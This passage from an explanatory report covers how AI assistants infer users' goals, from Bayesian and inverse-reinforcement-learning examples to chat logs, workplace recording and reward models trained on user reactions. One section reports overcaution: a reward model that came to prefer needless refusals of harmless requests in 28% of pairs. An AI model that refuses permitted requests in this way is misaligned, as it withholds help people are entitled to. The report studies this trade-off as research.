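The same three evenings now make "learn" the more likely goal, at about 57%. Watching videos is only weak evidence against it, since even a keen student would do so half the time. Someone who only wanted to relax would rarely resist the app, which makes the evening of study strong evidence for "learn".

The two models also lead the assistant to help differently. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a system loses least on average if it acts on the average of the candidate rewards, weighted by probability. Under the first model, study has an average value of 0.08 × 2 = 0.16 and videos 0.92 × 1 = 0.92, so the assistant should leave the learner alone. Under the second, study has an average value of 0.57 × 2 = 1.14 and videos 0.43, so the assistant should have a lesson ready. These averages exclude the extra pull of the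 app, which affects what the learner does but not what the learner wants.

Observing more evenings doesn't make the models agree. If the pattern continues for thirty evenings, twenty spent on videos and ten on study, the probability of "learn" is about 95% under the second model and below one in a billion under the first.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Real actions come in long sequences, and applying the Boltzmann formula one step at a time can wrongly give equally good sequences different probabilities. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with three equally good routes from A to B. One leaves A by its own road, while the other two share a road and then fork. If the formula applies at each junction, a driver at A picks each of the two roads half the time, so the route with its own road gets a probability of 50% and the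 other two get 25% each.

Their solution was to apply the exponential rule to whole routes:

P(route) ∝ exp(total reward of the route)

Now each of the three routes has a probability of one third. To learn the weights, the algorithm compares the feature totals of the routes people drove with the totals its current weights predict. If drivers use more motorway than predicted, the algorithm raises the weight on motorways. It stops when the totals match. Many probability distributions over the routes would produce matching totals, and the rule selects the one with the highest entropy, which gives the method its name.

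Ziebart and colleagues tested the algorithm on location records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. The map had over 300,000 road segments, and the algorithm described each route by 22 features, including the miles of each type of road and the number of left and right turns. It learned from a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of 7,403 others, given the start and destination of each.

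| Method | Share of distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of the distance correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Boltzmann choice at each junction, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Boltzmann choice over whole routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Inferring the drivers' preferences worked clearly better than assuming they take the fastest road, and treating each route as a whole added a smaller gain. Taxi driving suits the method unusually well because the map is complete, the destination is known, and experienced drivers have practised the task for years. There is no such map for an evening at home, and whoever builds the assistant has to decide what the features are.

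The test also measured only whether the model could predict routes. A driver who always avoids a bridge may dislike it or may not know that it has reopened, and both explanations predict the next trip equally well. To help the driver, for example by mentioning that the bridge is open, an assistant has to determine which explanation is true.

### Many kinds of behaviour, one formula

Besides doing a task from start to finish, people can reveal their goals by pushing a robot's arm aside, choosing between two clips or switching the robot off. Jeon and colleagues showed that the same calculation can cover all of these if the robot treats each one as a choice and takes into account what else the person could have done. They call this reward-rational choice. The designer must specify which options the person chose from and how each option translates into robot behaviour, since a reward function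 can score a robot's path but not a shove or a sentence.

| What the person does | What they could have done instead | What the robot compares |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a task | Done it in any other way | The path shown and every other possible path |
| Picks one of two clips | Picked the other | The two clips |
| Pushes the robot off its path | Pushed differently, or not at all | The paths that would follow from each push |
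| Switches the robot off | Left it running | Stopping now and carrying on as planned |
| Gives an instruction | Given a different instruction | The typical paths that obey each instruction |
| Rewards or punishes the robot | Done the opposite | What the robot did and what the person expected |

For example, suppose a robot is about to cross three squares of rug on its way to a door. Its owner can leave it alone or correct it with a nudge or a firm push. The robot turns either push into a complete path by smoothly bending its planned route through the position it was pushed to, keeping the same start and end. A nudge leaves one square of rug on the path and adds one step, while a firm push avoids the rug and adds two steps.

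The robot considers two goals the owner might have. If the owner cares about the rug, each square of rug subtracts 1 point and each extra step subtracts 0.5. If the owner cares only about speed, each extra step still subtracts 0.5, but the rug subtracts nothing. For simplicity, this scoring ignores the effort of pushing.

| Owner's option | Value if the rug matters | Value if only speed matters |
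|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | −3 | 0 |
| Nudge | −1 − 0.5 = −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Firm push | −1 | −1 |

The owner pushes firmly. With β at 1,

P(push | rug matters) = e⁻¹ / (e⁻³ + e⁻¹·⁵ + e⁻¹) = 0.368 / 0.641 = 0.574

P(push | only speed matters) = e⁻¹ / (e⁰ + e⁻⁰·⁵ + e⁻¹) = 0.368 / 1.974 = 0.186

and with equal priors

P(rug matters | push) = 0.574 / (0.574 + 0.186) = 0.75

The path after the push is worth −1 under both goals, so the robot can't use that value alone to tell which goal the owner has. All the evidence comes from the options the owner passed up. For an owner in a hurry, doing nothing would have been a much better choice.

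The result therefore depends on correctly identifying what the person could have done. Suppose the owner has a weak wrist and can manage only a nudge. A robot that knows this will treat the nudge as the strongest correction available and put the chance that the rug matters at 68%. A robot that wrongly assumes a firm push was possible will put it at 53% and learn almost nothing. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) studies this problem with simulated people of limited ability. It compares robots that know which demonstrations a person can give with robots that assume the person can give any demonstration.

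Jeon and colleagues interpret switching a robot off as a choice to have it stop at that moment rather than continue with its plan. If someone lunges for the switch as the robot nears the stairs, the robot can learn that its plan was very bad and avoid similar plans in future. Here too, the robot can draw the wrong conclusion if its list of options is incomplete. If the owner switched it off because it was bedtime, a robot with only "stop" and "carry on" in its model would wrongly conclude that something was wrong with its route.

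A robot can learn more from an instruction by considering what the speaker didn't say. It could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still forever. But somebody who wanted it to stand still would have said so, so the robot can infer that it should keep moving and stay dry. Praise and punishment also need interpreting, because experiments have found that people reward or punish a learner based on how its performance compares with what they expected. The same action can therefore earn praise from one person and a scolding from another.

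A robot can combine evidence from different kinds of behaviour by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind if people are more reliable at some than at others. Jeon and colleagues tested such combinations in simulated grids of 25 by 25 squares. Demonstrations narrowed the possible goals fastest at first, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. Jeon and colleagues also suggest treating the kind of feedback as a choice, because someone who switches the robot off has decided that a nudge would not be enough.

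### What a room reveals about its owner

The state of a room may contain evidence of a person's goals before a robot has seen that person do anything. In the main example of *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), a woman called Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door. A vase stands in the way, and Alice forgets to mention it. The robot has never seen her walk through the room, but it can see that the vase is unbroken even though she has been living around it for some time.

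The robot imagines the different pasts that could have led to the room as it now stands, and asks how likely each would be under each candidate goal:

P(room | goal) = sum of P(past | goal) over all pasts that end in this room

This evidence can be strong. Suppose the direct route across the room breaks the vase, and the effort of walking round it counts as 1 point against the longer route. If Alice doesn't care about the vase, the Boltzmann formula with β at 1 has her walk round it 27% of the time. If she cares enough that breaking it counts as 5 points against the direct route, she walks round it 98% of the time. After one crossing, an intact vase raises the probability that she cares from 50% to about 79%. After five crossings, treated as separate choices, the probability is 99.8%, because someone indifferent to the vase would almost certainly have broken it by then.

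Shah and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm and tested it in five small simulated worlds. They compared it with a robot that followed its stated reward literally and with two that were also penalised for changing the world. In the room with the vase, the literal robot broke the vase and the others went round it. Another world had a toy train running along a track. A robot penalised for any departure from the original scene broke the train at once, which stopped it from leaving its original position. The new algorithm inferred nothing about Alice's wishes from the train's position, so it left the train alone. It could also infer tasks Alice wanted done. When it found a basket of apples near some trees, it inferred that she wanted apples picked and picked more without being instructed to.

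The method failed when the vase stood in a part of the room that Alice had no reason to cross. Her usual routes would have left the vase intact whether or not she cared about it, so its condition was not evidence of her preferences, and the robot walked through it. Surprisingly, the robot did better when Alice's starting position was uncertain. The inference then had to include possible pasts in which she would have passed the vase, so finding it intact was again evidence that she cared about it.

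The robot also needs to know roughly how long Alice has been active. If it assumes a hundred steps when she has taken far fewer, two apples in the basket look like evidence that she hardly cares about apples. The same mistake does little harm to the inference about the vase, since a longer history would have given her more chances to break it.

These worlds were tiny, and the researchers gave the robot the relevant features and a perfect model of the effects of its actions. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with trained neural networks. From a single snapshot of a simulated body performing a skill, the algorithm could reproduce that skill. The snapshot came from a policy that was optimal for the skill, whereas most rooms reflect several people's habits, compromises and neglect. The principle still applies to ordinary software.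 An assistant that opens a folder of invoices, all named by date, has good reason to name the next one the same way. If it finds forty files on the desktop called "untitled", it should be slower to infer a preference, because the owner may not have bothered to name them.

### Goals written in words

All of these calculations need to be given a list of candidate goals, or of features to build them from. If the right goal is missing, Bayes' rule divides the probability among the wrong ones. The calculation for the Spanish learner left out someone who is happy with one evening of study in three. If we add this goal as "mix", with a 2/3 probability of watching videos each evening, the probability of the three evenings under it is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.148. With equal priors and the original model of the person, "mix" now gets 49%, "relax" falls from 92% to 47%, and "learn" falls to 4%. The earlier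 92% compared "relax" only with "learn", so it could not show that a better explanation was missing.

Language models can now write the candidate goals. Given the three evenings and the learner's remark about Spanish, a model might propose that the learner wants to speak to relatives before a summer visit but has no energy left after work. Jin and colleagues had a model write personas of this kind from users' past conversations, and some systems write them from screenshots of a person's computer. Nobody has to list "relatives" or "summer" as features in advance. The model can also use evidence that is hard to put into a formula, such as a flight booking or a joke about forgetting every verb. The learner can then read the description and object to it.

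In the explicit calculation, readers can see that two assumptions, about delayed rewards and the pull of an app, moved the result from 8% to 57%, and they can dispute either one. A language model makes similar assumptions when it calls someone tired or uncommitted, but it doesn't have to state them. A developer can ask the model for percentages, but these won't necessarily follow Bayes' rule or change by the right amount after a fourth evening. The model may also favour a goal because it fits a familiar story, and far more people have written about being too tired to study than about being content with one lesson in three.

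A developer can instead have the language model propose the goals and estimate how likely each evening's actions would be under each goal, and have an ordinary program do the multiplication. People can then inspect and change the numbers again. But the numbers are still the model's estimates of how a tired person behaves, and any goal the model didn't propose still gets zero probability.

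## What everyday data are used, and how were they obtained?

The assistant in the Spanish example had a complete record of three evenings. Developers work with records that are far larger but full of gaps: chat logs, traces of what people do in software, viewing histories, screen recordings, video from head-mounted cameras and readings from wristbands. Each covers only some people and some parts of their lives, so a model trained on it will learn little about the rest.

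### Chat logs

A chat log contains the user's messages, the chatbot's replies and usually the time of each message. The companies that run chatbots hold the largest logs but seldom release them, so much published research relies on a few open collections.

The best documented dataset is *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024). To build it, the researchers put two chatbots, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and demonstrations. Anyone could use the chatbots free of charge and without an account, but users had to accept a data agreement and then confirm in a second window that the researchers could publish their conversations. The public version contains 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 internet addresses, held between April 2023 and May 2024.

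About 59% of these conversations consist of one request and one answer. WildChat doesn't record whether the user copied the answer, so nobody can tell whether they got what they needed or gave up.

Zhao and colleagues warn that their users were probably not typical. Many must have worked in computing, since they found the chatbots on Hugging Face, and others followed links from Reddit. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, an automatic classifier labelled only 6.7% of opening requests in English as coding and 62% as help with writing, although the researchers had thought these users might ask a lot of coding questions. About 22% of the conversations came from IP addresses in the United States, 16% from Russia and 10% from China. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China then, which may be why a free substitute was popular there.

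Anonymity also affected what people asked for. At least one of two automatic filters flagged 10.5% of user messages as toxic, though both flagged only 3.7%. Most of the messages OpenAI's filter flagged were sexual. The same filter flagged about half as many user messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with 25 different models.

LMSYS-Chat-1M has its own biases. Some of its conversations come from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and someone testing a chatbot may abandon a conversation for reasons unrelated to the answer. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) also notes that LMSYS-Chat-1M contains less information about its users than WildChat does. The two datasets also differ in subject matter. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing chat logs, describes a cluster of conversations in WildChat about writing prompts for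 the image generator Midjourney, and a cluster in LMSYS-Chat-1M about chemistry.

A goal that lasts for weeks shows up only across many conversations, so researchers need to know which ones belong to the same person. WildChat replaces each internet address with a hash, a code that stays the same for that address without revealing it. The hash doesn't reliably identify a person, because a whole office can share one address and a phone can change address halfway through a chat. The problem is worse in WildChat-4.8M, a later and larger release. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, kept 2,522,330 conversations from 1,830,631 addresses after cleaning the data. That is about 1.4 conversations per address, far too few to reveal a habit. One cleaning step had removed 3,099 addresses that accounted for 677,000 conversations. The data also contain huge,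 unexplained spikes in daily traffic, and the study presents its findings about individual users with caution.

Researchers narrow the data further. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started from the 46% of WildChat conversations that were in English, left out immediate refusals and sexual or adversarial chats, and sampled 100,000 of the rest. For their training experiments, Jin and colleagues kept only users with enough history and meaningful feedback. Both selections suit their purposes, but a model trained on the second learns mainly from people who complain.

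### How often do users give feedback?

Two groups have counted the feedback in WildChat, and their results appear to conflict. As noted earlier, Jin and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, classed 26.5% of user messages as new attempts with feedback and 1.25% as praise. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tsinghua University, found that about 82% of follow-up messages gave no explicit verdict on the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

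Jin and colleagues calculated their percentages from all user messages, but 27% of those are opening requests, which cannot be feedback. Peng and colleagues sampled 10,000 follow-ups, so excluding the opening requests from Jin and colleagues' data makes the two sets of figures easier to compare.

| Jin and colleagues' category | Share of all user messages | Share of follow-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Opening request | 27.07% | n/a |
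| New request | 40.40% | 55.4% |
| New attempt with feedback | 26.51% | 36.3% |
| Same request repeated, no feedback | 4.77% | 6.5% |
| Praise or satisfaction | 1.25% | 1.7% |

This adjustment widens the gap to 36% against 17%, so most of the difference must come from the categories. Jin and colleagues counted any message that refined the request or added a clarification, while Peng and colleagues looked for an opinion of the previous answer. If someone receives a draft cover letter and types, "Now mention that I speak Polish," Jin and colleagues' scheme counts the message as a new attempt with feedback. Peng and colleagues' scheme would probably label it neutral, because the user has not said that anything was wrong with the draft.

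Peng and colleagues also checked 200 of the classified messages by hand. Among the neutral ones, about 86% were unrelated new requests and 14% were relevant follow-up questions. Adding those follow-up questions, about 11% of the whole sample, to the 17% that were negative gives about 28%, which is much closer to 36%. The remaining difference may be because the two groups sorted messages with different language models (GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b), or because they distinguished new requests from revised ones differently.

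Both groups found that praise is rare, so a developer who used only users' explicit judgments would be training mostly on complaints. Some of those complaints are unjustified. Peng and colleagues found some users objecting when a model had correctly refused a sensitive request. Persistent users are also heavily represented. Jin and colleagues counted 83% of user messages after the fifth turn of a conversation as new attempts with feedback. Three quarters of WildChat's conversations were with GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than today's models, and Jin and colleagues expect the percentages to change considerably as models improve.

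### What people do with an answer

Software can record what users do after an AI answers, such as copying, editing or undoing its output. Developers call these records telemetry. A code editor, for example, can log that a programmer accepted a suggested line and deleted it forty seconds later, whereas a chat log would contain only the suggestion. Cursor uses such reactions to train its coding model, but companies publish very little of this data, so outsiders cannot say how much exists. The data covers only a product's customers, who in Cursor's case are programmers. It also leaves out the reasons for their actions, and a programmer may delete a good line because the plan has changed.

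Recommender systems keep logs of what they showed people and what people chose. Microsoft's public MIND collection covers a million readers of its news service over six weeks in late 2019, and logs more than 15 million times the service showed someone a list of stories. It records the stories each reader passed over as well as the ones they clicked, which matters because, as with the robot and the rug, the evidence in a choice depends on what else the person could have done. But the service picked the list, so a reader who cares about gardening and never sees a gardening story leaves no sign of that interest. MIND also includes only people who clicked at least five stories in that period, so it leaves out those who looked at the headlines and left.

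### Cameras and wristbands

People rarely write down how they do physical tasks such as opening a stiff jar, so robotics researchers use video filmed from the point of view of the person doing the task. Ego4D, a collection made by Meta and a group of universities, contains 3,670 hours of everyday activity filmed by 931 people in nine countries. That is about four hours per person, which is enough to show how someone chops an onion but not whether they cook every night or only for guests. Video also doesn't record how hard the hand is gripping, which is needed to control a robot's hand.

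Wristbands and watches record for much longer but in much less detail. In 2024, Google researchers trained a model on up to 40 million hours of heart rate, skin temperature, movement and other readings from more than 165,000 people. Such readings cannot show what the wearer was trying to do. A fast pulse, for example, could come from a run or an argument. These collections also leave out people who cannot afford a device, don't want to wear one or haven't agreed to share their data.

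### Consumer chats and training defaults

WildChat's users had to agree to the collection of their conversations before they could type anything. The companies that run the main consumer chatbots have generally been able to train on a user's conversations until the user turns a setting off.

By late 2025, OpenAI could train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user switched off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting. Google had a similar control for Gemini, and human reviewers could read some of the conversations. Anthropic previously did not train on ordinary consumer chats by default. In August 2025, it began asking users of its Claude chatbot whether to allow training, with the switch already on. It also extended storage from 30 days to five years for those who left it on. Companies often revise these terms, so users may need to recheck their earlier choices.

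Under OpenAI's policy at the time, the company could train on a whole conversation if the user gave any answer in it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even if that user had turned training off.

OpenAI and Anthropic excluded business accounts from training by default. This protects employers' secrets, but it leaves much ordinary office work out of the chats these companies can use, so AI developers have looked for it elsewhere.

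### Recording people at work

In April 2026, Meta told its staff in the United States that it was installing software on their computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) quotes internal memos about the tool, which Meta called the Model Capability Initiative. Meta wanted to improve its models at things people do without thinking, such as choosing from a dropdown menu. Andrew Bosworth, the company's chief technology officer, also wanted its agents to "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene", so he hoped to use employees' corrections as implicit feedback. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the recordings would be used in training and said the company would not use them to assess performance.

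Staff in the United States could not opt out. RTÉ's *Why every click you make at work* reports that the tool ran across hundreds of websites, including LinkedIn and Slack. Employees worried that it would capture passwords, immigration papers and health information, and by early June more than 1,500 had signed a petition against it. Toohey's *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (2026), citing the BBC, reports that Meta then let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. Later that month, Meta suspended the programme after an engineer discovered that people across the company could open the recorded data, including private conversations. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that the programme was still suspended in September and that Meta said participation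 would be optional if it returned. Meta has not disclosed whether it trained any model on the data.

The law determines whose habits end up in recordings like these. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that the United States has no federal limit on monitoring workers, and that state laws at most require employers to inform them. Valerio De Stefano, a law professor at York University in Toronto, said that European law would probably prohibit such monitoring. German courts allow keystroke logging only in exceptional cases, such as suspicion of a serious crime. An agent trained on lawful recordings of this kind would therefore learn mostly from Americans, and in Meta's case from the staff of a technology company.

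AI developers can also buy records from companies that have closed. Spirit Airlines, an American carrier, shut down in May 2026, and Google agreed to pay $10 million for its internal data. The data include calendars and spreadsheets (Axios, *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*, 2026) and an estimated 100 million emails (Smalley, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*, 2026). The flight attendants' union objected, and 121 members of Congress criticised the deal. Google then agreed to leave out medical data, drug test results, disciplinary records and identity documents. It also promised not to try to identify anyone, and accepted a review by an independent assessor chosen jointly with the union. The union withdrew its objection on 9 November, and a judge approved the sale on 17 November.

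One of the union's earlier concerns applies to almost any data about long-term goals. The union worried that removing names might still preserve "referential integrity", meaning that records of the same person stay connected (Fortune, 2026). If a program replaces a name with "Employee 4821" everywhere, a reader can still follow Employee 4821 through years of emails, and one message about a daughter's wedding in Tampa may reveal who that is. Breaking those connections would protect the employee better, but it would also destroy the evidence of what that person was working towards from month to month, which developers studying long-term goals want. Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center who backed the union in court, doubts that anonymising can fully remove the risk, according to EPIC's *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails*.

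Contractors who are paid to train AI also supply records of their work. According to RTÉ, OpenAI has reportedly asked some of them to upload real documents and spreadsheets from past and current jobs. Scale AI runs Outlier, a platform where people write questions for models and rank the models' answers. These rankings are explicit feedback, but Outlier also tracks the people who make them. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026) reports that the European privacy group noyb is filing complaints about how Outlier tracks its 900,000 workers.

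### What personal agents can see

A personal agent can reach data that used to be kept in separate places. When one of OpenAI's Dots signs in to a website for its user, it can see the same pages the user would, which might include bank statements, school messages or a shopping history. Early mishaps with Meta's Muse showed that it can reach even encrypted messages.

An agent's access to data does not prove that the company trains on it. An agent may read an inbox to find a flight number and keep nothing, or it may only add "prefers morning flights" to its user model. Showing that the company also trained on the inbox requires a policy or company statement that covers that data. The reported mishaps with Muse concern what the agent opened and sent, not training. Meta has not confirmed that it trained even on the workplace recordings it collected expressly for that purpose.

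### Bystanders, absent people and people who know they are observed

Someone who agrees to share their data usually shares other people's too. A user who asks a chatbot how to answer a difficult email pastes in the email, but its sender was never asked for consent. Recordings of an employee's Slack window capture messages from colleagues, including some in countries where the employer could not have recorded them directly. Passengers and suppliers who wrote to Spirit had no part in the union's negotiations. Ego4D dealt with this partly by blurring faces in its videos. Text is harder to anonymise, because a description of a sister's divorce can identify her even with every name removed.

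Many people hardly appear in these records, including those who don't use chatbots, who work with their hands away from a camera, or who speak a language few other users speak. Others appear but give little evidence of what they want. Jin and colleagues found that some WildChat users offered almost no feedback, while others showed clear and consistent preferences. If a developer weights every message equally, a talkative minority will have more influence than a silent majority, who may well be satisfied.

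People also change their behaviour when they know someone is recording them. After newspapers revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency in June 2013, views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell, as the legal scholar Jonathon Penney later documented. The pause button at Meta would probably have a similar effect on training data. Employees would use it when they opened a payslip, a visa application or a message from a doctor, so an agent trained on the remaining recordings would have few examples of how people handle the documents they care about most. Awareness may also have the opposite effect. Jin and colleagues expect people to give more feedback once they know a model learns from it. Those users would be trying to teach the model, so a developer who treated their messages as unguarded reactions would misread them.

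## How are users' reactions turned into a training signal?

A user who replies "you left out the costs" gives the developer useful information, but a training algorithm needs a number, or at least two answers with one marked as better. Developers can have another language model grade the reply, or have the chatbot use it to write a better answer. They can also estimate what it means when a user doesn't respond, or record whether the user kept the work. All of these methods depend on assumptions about people, and a wrong assumption changes what the model learns.

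### Grading the next message

In February 2026, Peng and colleagues used WildChat conversations to train a reward model called WildReward. They kept conversations in English and Chinese and removed requests that involved images, web searches or outside documents. They then used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to estimate from each user's next message how satisfied the user was with the previous answer.

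| Level | What the user might write | Training label |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "No, this is useless." | 1 |
| Error correction | "You left out the costs." | 2 |
| Neutral or unclear | "Next question." | Dropped |
| Positive engagement | "Nice! Would that work in a bigger garden?" | 3 |
| Explicit satisfaction | "Thanks, that fixed it." | 4 |

Because users seldom praise an answer, the researchers relabelled a neutral message as positive if it came within two turns of a positive one on a similar subject. They checked only 20 cases, and the rule held in 18. Relabelling added about 12,300 positive examples, an increase of 29%. After they dropped the remaining neutral messages, they had about 186,000 examples.

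Some of these labels come from gpt-oss-120b's own assessment of the answer rather than from the user's reaction. Its instructions required it to rely on strong evidence in the user's message, but allowed it to assess the answer itself when the message was unclear. It could then label a good answer as positive engagement and a poor one as rejection. In an earlier sample, complaints outnumbered praise by 17 to 1, but the published figures imply a ratio of only about 2.4 to 1 in the training set. The relabelling rule accounts for less than a quarter of the positive examples, and the model's own assessments probably account for many of the others.

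The labels have an order, but the distance between them is unknown. Nobody can say whether moving from "useless" to "you left out the costs" is as big an improvement as moving from there to "nice". Peng and colleagues therefore used ordinal regression, which turns each label *y* into three yes-or-no questions: is it above 1, above 2, and above 3? The reward model estimates a probability for each, and training minimises

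L = −Σ [1(y > k) × log P(y > k) + (1 − 1(y > k)) × log(1 − P(y > k))], summed over k = 1, 2, 3

where 1(y > k) is 1 if the label is above k and 0 otherwise. The final reward is

R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

Suppose the model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 for "yes" on the three questions about an answer. The answer's reward is then 2.6, between a correction and positive engagement. If the user reacted with positive engagement, the correct labels for the three questions are yes, yes and no, and the loss is 0.72. If the user rejected the answer outright, the loss is 3.32, so training changes the model much more.

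Peng and colleagues compared WildReward with eight conventional reward models, which developers typically train on large sets of human choices between two answers. The larger version of WildReward has 8 billion weights, while some of the conventional models have 70 billion.

| Test | WildReward-8B | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 92.2 |
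| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| PPE, human preference | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |

WildReward comes first on two of the seven tests, the hard part of RM-Bench and PPE correctness. The former tests whether a reward model can pick the factually correct answer when style and length favour a wrong one, and the latter also rewards factual accuracy. Peng and colleagues suggest that real users complain about long, wrong answers, which teaches the model not to reward their polish. That is plausible, although gpt-oss-120b's own judgements of quality may also have helped. On RewardBench, WildReward beats only one of the eight models it is compared with. It also falls slightly short of the best model at predicting human preferences, even though its training data came from real conversations.

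### Users who disliked a justified refusal

If a developer treats complaints about justified refusals as evidence of bad answers, the reward model learns that refusing was a mistake.

Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to look for such cases among the negative examples and corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the data. They then trained the smaller version of WildReward with and without this correction and tested both models on pairs of answers to dangerous requests, where the refusal was the right choice, and to harmless ones, where the helpful answer was.

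| Training data | Dangerous requests: picks the refusal | Harmless requests: picks the helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| With both corrections | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without corrected refusals | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Without relabelled neutral messages | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| With neither | 39.7% | 95.5% |

Without those 572 corrections, accuracy on dangerous requests fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. The drop may have been this large because the data contained few other examples of good refusals for the model to learn from.

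But the correction also made the reward model worse at harmless requests, where it now preferred an unnecessary refusal in 28% of pairs, up from 3%. A chatbot trained on it might refuse to explain how to kill a process on a computer. The average of the two scores rose from about 63% to 81%, and most developers would accept that trade for a public chatbot. Still, a developer cannot work out the right balance between the two kinds of error from users' complaints alone.

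### From reward model to chatbot

To test whether the rewards were useful, Peng and colleagues used them to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The chatbot wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 requests, and WildReward scored them. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make the highest-scoring answer to each request more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely. The chatbot's average score on six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6. When ArmoRM, one of the conventional reward models, scored the answers instead, the average rose to 60.4.

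The gain depended on collecting new answers during training. When the researchers collected all the answers beforehand, the average rose only to 58.6. A chatbot's mistakes change as it trains, and answers collected beforehand contain no evidence about its new mistakes.

WildReward gives an answer the same score regardless of who asked for it. When Peng and colleagues built a test set of 948 reactions, they also removed complaints that reflected personal taste rather than a fault in the answer. This makes sense for measuring general quality, but those complaints are some of the most useful data for an assistant that serves one person.

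### Rewriting the answer for a particular user

Jin and colleagues kept those differences between users in a method they call reinforcement learning from human interaction. Each training example paired the answer a user had complained about with the chatbot's rewrite, and included the user's persona.

The training step is DPO with the persona added. It maximises

log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺ | x, p) / π₀(y⁺ | x, p)) − log(π(y⁻ | x, p) / π₀(y⁻ | x, p))])

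Here *x* is the conversation, *p* is the persona, *y*⁺ is the rewrite and *y*⁻ is the original answer. π is the probability the chatbot now gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how much a given change in probability affects that value. At the start π equals π₀, so both logarithms are 0 and σ gives 0.5. If training makes the rewrite ten times as likely as before and the original a tenth as likely, σ rises to 0.61 when β is 0.1. σ keeps rising as these changes grow, but by smaller and smaller amounts, so the pairs the chatbot still gets wrong have the most influence on training.

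Many requests have no follow-up to learn from. For each of these, the chatbot generated 64 candidate answers, and an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored them using the persona. If the persona included a preference for statistics, for example, answers with statistics should score higher. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers then became a training pair.

Jin and colleagues tested the trained chatbot on 100 WildChat users, using the last five conversations from each, which they had held back. OpenAI's o3 compared the chatbot's answers with ChatGPT's original ones, judging how well they suited the user and which the user would prefer overall. The researchers also ran AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of following instructions in which another model picks the better of two answers and the score is adjusted for length. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each version won without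 a persona in the prompt.

| Training | Suits the user | Overall preference | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original Llama model | 38.2 | 32.5 | 20.9 |
| Rewrites made without seeing the user's comment | 52.5 | 46.3 | 34.7 |
| Rewrites guided by the comment | 54.6 | 52.0 | 35.2 |
| Rewards that ignore the user | 52.7 | 47.9 | 77.0 |
| Rewards based on the persona | 61.0 | 51.3 | 77.9 |

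The main result is 77.9% on AlpacaEval, but rewards that ignored the user had already reached 77.0%, so nearly all of the improvement came from training on fresh answers with a good general reward model. The persona made much more difference to how well answers suited the individual, adding 8.3 points. Rewriting an answer using the user's comment raised overall preference by 5.7 points compared with rewriting it without the comment. Adding a persona to the prompt raised the comment-guided chatbot's score for suiting the user to 62.5%, though it then followed instructions slightly less well. In a small study, ten people preferred the trained chatbots to the original Llama model in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons.

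To avoid training Llama on ChatGPT's writing, Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with ones from Llama. This meant that a complaint about missing dates could be attached to a new answer full of them. To reduce this and other kinds of noise, they filtered out rewrites that scored below the original and pairs of low overall quality. Training gained only about 3 points on each kind of test without the filter, compared with roughly 20 with it. The filter used a conventional reward model, so the method still depends on explicit human judgements collected earlier.

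For mathematics, no public collection of real conversations was suitable, so the researchers simulated the users. They took 10,000 wrong solutions in which people had marked the faulty steps, and had the simulated user write something like "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Training on the chatbot's corrected solutions raised its average on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, including on science questions that were not in the training data. The simulated user never gave the right answer, but it always pointed to the mistake, which a real student stuck on the same problem often couldn't do.

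Both groups found that variety among users helps. Peng and colleagues' reward models did better when the same amount of data came from ten times as many users. Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users with a few conversations each than from ten users with many.

### When the user does nothing

All of this requires the user to write something. In most products, users more often read the answer and leave, and Wang and colleagues developed ImplicitRM to learn from that. It starts from their rule that a user copies an answer only if they both like it and act on that preference.

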